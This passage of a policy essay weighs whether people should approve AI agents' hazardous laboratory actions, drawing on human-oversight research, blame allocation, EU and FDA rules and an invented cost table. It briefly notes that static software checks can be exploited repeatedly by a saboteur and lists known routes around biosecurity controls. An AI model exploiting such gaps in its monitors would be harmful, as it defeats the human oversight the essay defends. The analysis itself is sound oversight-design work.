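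Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose works, not simply to remove the human. The public would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it. A laboratory rule that only requires a person to sign invites rubber-stamping. Applied to laboratories, his approach would instead require evidence that approvers catch most planted hazards, and an outside body such as a funder would examine the results.

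Government decisions also differ from laboratory sign-off. An official may have to judge hundreds of cases on contested questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An approver for a narrow class of laboratory actions sees few requests and can often decide by checking something visible, such as whether anything has grown on the test plate. Green's evidence is therefore a strong objection to requiring approval for everything an agent does, but a weaker one to requiring it for a dozen shipments a year.

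### Who takes the blame?

Even a competent approver may be held responsible for a failure they lacked the power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person in this position to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

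Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then jammed open and the cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

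Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the headline left out the roles of managers and designers. Managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Designers had built a control room that hid the state of the reactor.

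In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

An approver might let an agent empty acid into a waste tank because the screen doesn't show that the tank already contains bleach. Investigators would then find the approver's signature on the record, but not the signatures of the person who designed the screen or the manager who allowed thirty seconds for each request.

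Required sign-off can leave approvers blamed for mistakes caused by a poor display or a rushed schedule, but removing the approver would fix neither problem. The requirement can instead hold people responsible only for what they control. Approvers would need a right to see the relevant evidence, enough time to examine it, and protection from punishment for refusing in good faith. The laboratory would remain responsible for the display, the staffing and the limits, whoever signed. Each signature should also record what the person checked, so that a technician who only confirmed a label isn't later held responsible for judging the biology.

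If a laboratory can't give approvers this much control, it should not describe their signatures as a safeguard.

### Should the rule insist on a person?

If software catches more hazards than people do, a law requiring human sign-off could preserve the worse method. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands that its testers mostly approved. A legislator who looked only at those figures would require the classifier and make human sign-off optional.

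But those were software commands, and nobody has published a comparable detection rate for a checker of laboratory actions. A classifier that recognises a command to delete a database may not recognise an action that would make a protein foam. Software also usually can't read a label on the back of a tube unless it has a camera and a way to turn the tube.

Human and software checks can work together. Tang and colleagues recommend "critic" models, separate AI systems that examine an agent's output for errors and harmful recommendations, alongside human regulation. A rule could require both kinds of check for severe and irreversible actions. It could also let a laboratory replace a person with software once the software had caught more of the same planted hazards than the person did, so that the rule would not depend on how the two compare today.

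That exception would be harder to justify for sabotage, because a colleague may become suspicious after the third odd request, while a gap in software that doesn't change can be exploited repeatedly.

### What about laboratories that ignore the rule?

Requiring a biosafety officer's sign-off can't stop a laboratory owner who wants to make a weapon, because the owner can appoint themselves as approver or remove the lock. Stopping such owners is therefore not a good reason for the requirement.

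Outsiders still control some of what such a person needs. GovAI proposes requiring a biosafety certification or similar assurance from anyone who wants access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. A cloud laboratory can also apply its own sign-off to every customer. But the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, warns that physical obstacles to misuse are weakening. It lists insiders, unscreened vendors, DNA orders split into fragments and open-source models among the ways round them.

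Most laboratories outside the oversight system do not intend harm. GovAI describes a "grey zone" of hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories that work with dangerous material at the margins of the usual safety rules. Their aims are harmless or unclear, but they may have no biosafety staff. Requiring sign-off could help, if only by making them find a competent second person before they begin. The requirement would need to cover more laboratories than current US research oversight, which Batalis notes applies mainly to federally funded work.

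Sign-off takes staff time, which raises costs for laboratories that follow the rule. If two approvers each spent five minutes on every one of 2,000 yearly requests, review would take about 333 hours, and a competitor that skipped it could sell the same experiment for less. But if only 20 requests a year needed two approvers, and each approver spent half an hour on each request, review would take 20 hours, which is too little for competition to justify skipping it.

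Competitive pressure is also a reason to apply the rule to every laboratory. A rule that binds everyone avoids the disadvantage that a voluntary standard creates for careful laboratories, at least within one country. GovAI would add financial pressure by having insurers, grant-makers and investors take biosafety standards into account, and thinks stronger measures could reduce the incentive to cut corners. Financial pressure could reach companies that take no public research money, but not a firm that needs neither insurance nor investors.

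GovAI expects most of the additional biological work that AI makes possible to benefit medicine and public health, so a rule that slowed all of it would eventually harm patients as well as laboratories. This is the best reason to keep the list of covered actions short. Waiting a day before every incubation would delay new drugs, while waiting a day only before a pathogen leaves the building rarely would.

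### What do existing rules require?

The EU AI Act already has a two-person rule, though for a very different purpose. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using AI for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a database, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule has exceptions, including for some police and border work.

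The rule requires separate verification, which double checks in hospitals usually lack, but it is less strict about who the two people are. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A laboratory that copied this could count the scientist who started the agent as one of its two approvers. That would help against mistakes but give much less protection if the scientist intended harm.

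The rule also does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

Medicine manufacturing offers a closer parallel. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex on AI to its manufacturing guide for medicines. For critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allowed only models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input. It advised against using large language models in these applications, but allowed them for less critical tasks if a qualified person was responsible for checking the output. An agent built on a language model would therefore face a near-ban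 on critical work and human review of its other work.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic signatures (21 CFR Part 11) specify what makes a signature valid. A signed record must show the person's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. No two people may share a signature, and an organisation must run its system so that using someone else's signature would take at least two people working together. These specifications are useful for laboratory sign-off, but they don't establish which actions need it, and they apply only to records that the agency's other regulations require.

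One of those other regulations does require a second person to verify each ingredient that a worker adds to a batch of a drug. When automated equipment adds the ingredient, only the person verifying it is needed. The machine in effect replaces the first worker, whereas the nuclear precedent supports requiring two people besides the agent. The difference makes some sense, because dispensing equipment follows a fixed recipe and an agent may have written its own.

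When Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments' accounts of the meeting are political statements and can't be enforced. They also don't specify how many humans must decide, so they are consistent with one president deciding alone.

No EU or US law appears to require a person to approve an AI agent's physical actions in a research laboratory. The EU's AI Act does not list laboratory research as a high-risk use, and it exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. More broadly, the Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for safeguards on the most advanced models. Rules on pathogens, chemicals and workplace safety still apply when an agent runs a laboratory's instruments. They hold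 the institution responsible for a release but let it decide whether anyone should approve the agent's command beforehand.

### Four options

A rule-maker could let laboratories choose, require one approver, require two for a narrow class of actions, or prohibit the actions. The best option depends mostly on how much harm a hazardous action would do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 500 is hazardous. An approver's time and the resulting delay cost $200 a request, and a wrong refusal costs $1,000. One approver misses 30 per cent of hazards and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of safe requests. Two approvers with highly dependent errors miss 19.5 per cent of hazards and wrongly refuse 4 per cent of safe requests. Prohibition loses the action's $5,000 value. The table gives the expected cost per request, including the harm from missed hazards that go ahead.

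| Harm from one hazardous action | No rule | One approver | Two approvers | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20 | $226 | $444 | $5,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000 | $520 | $635 | $5,000 |
| $5 million | $10,000 | $3,220 | $2,390 | $5,000 |
| $50 million | $100,000 | $30,220 | $19,940 | $5,000 |

Each option is cheapest in one row of the table. One approver becomes worthwhile when the harm exceeds about $157,000, a second above about $1 million, and prohibition above nearly $12 million, so a single rule for all laboratory actions would be wrong for most of them.

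The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the approver caught only 13.6 per cent of hazards, one approver would cost $1,084 in the second row, slightly more than having no rule. If interlocks made hazardous requests ten times rarer, one approver would be cheaper than two even at $5 million. Good automated checks therefore reduce the need for human approval. The hazard rate matters as much as the quality of the approvers, but nobody knows what it is for laboratory agents. The calculation is least useful for a possible epidemic, because any dollar figure for the harm would be a guess.

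Legislators can't base a rule on calculations like these, but they can name kinds of action that usually belong in the lower rows, such as sending a live pathogen out of containment or exposing a person to an untested substance. Requiring two approvers suits actions that are always grave but sometimes legitimate. If no approver's judgement would be good enough, prohibition is more suitable. The US government now takes this approach to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

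A narrower prohibition would bar only agents from an action and still let people do it. This may cost far less than $5,000 each time, since a technician can often do the robot's work by hand. But it also puts the technician next to the material, where a splash or needle puncture could cause the infection the rule was meant to prevent.
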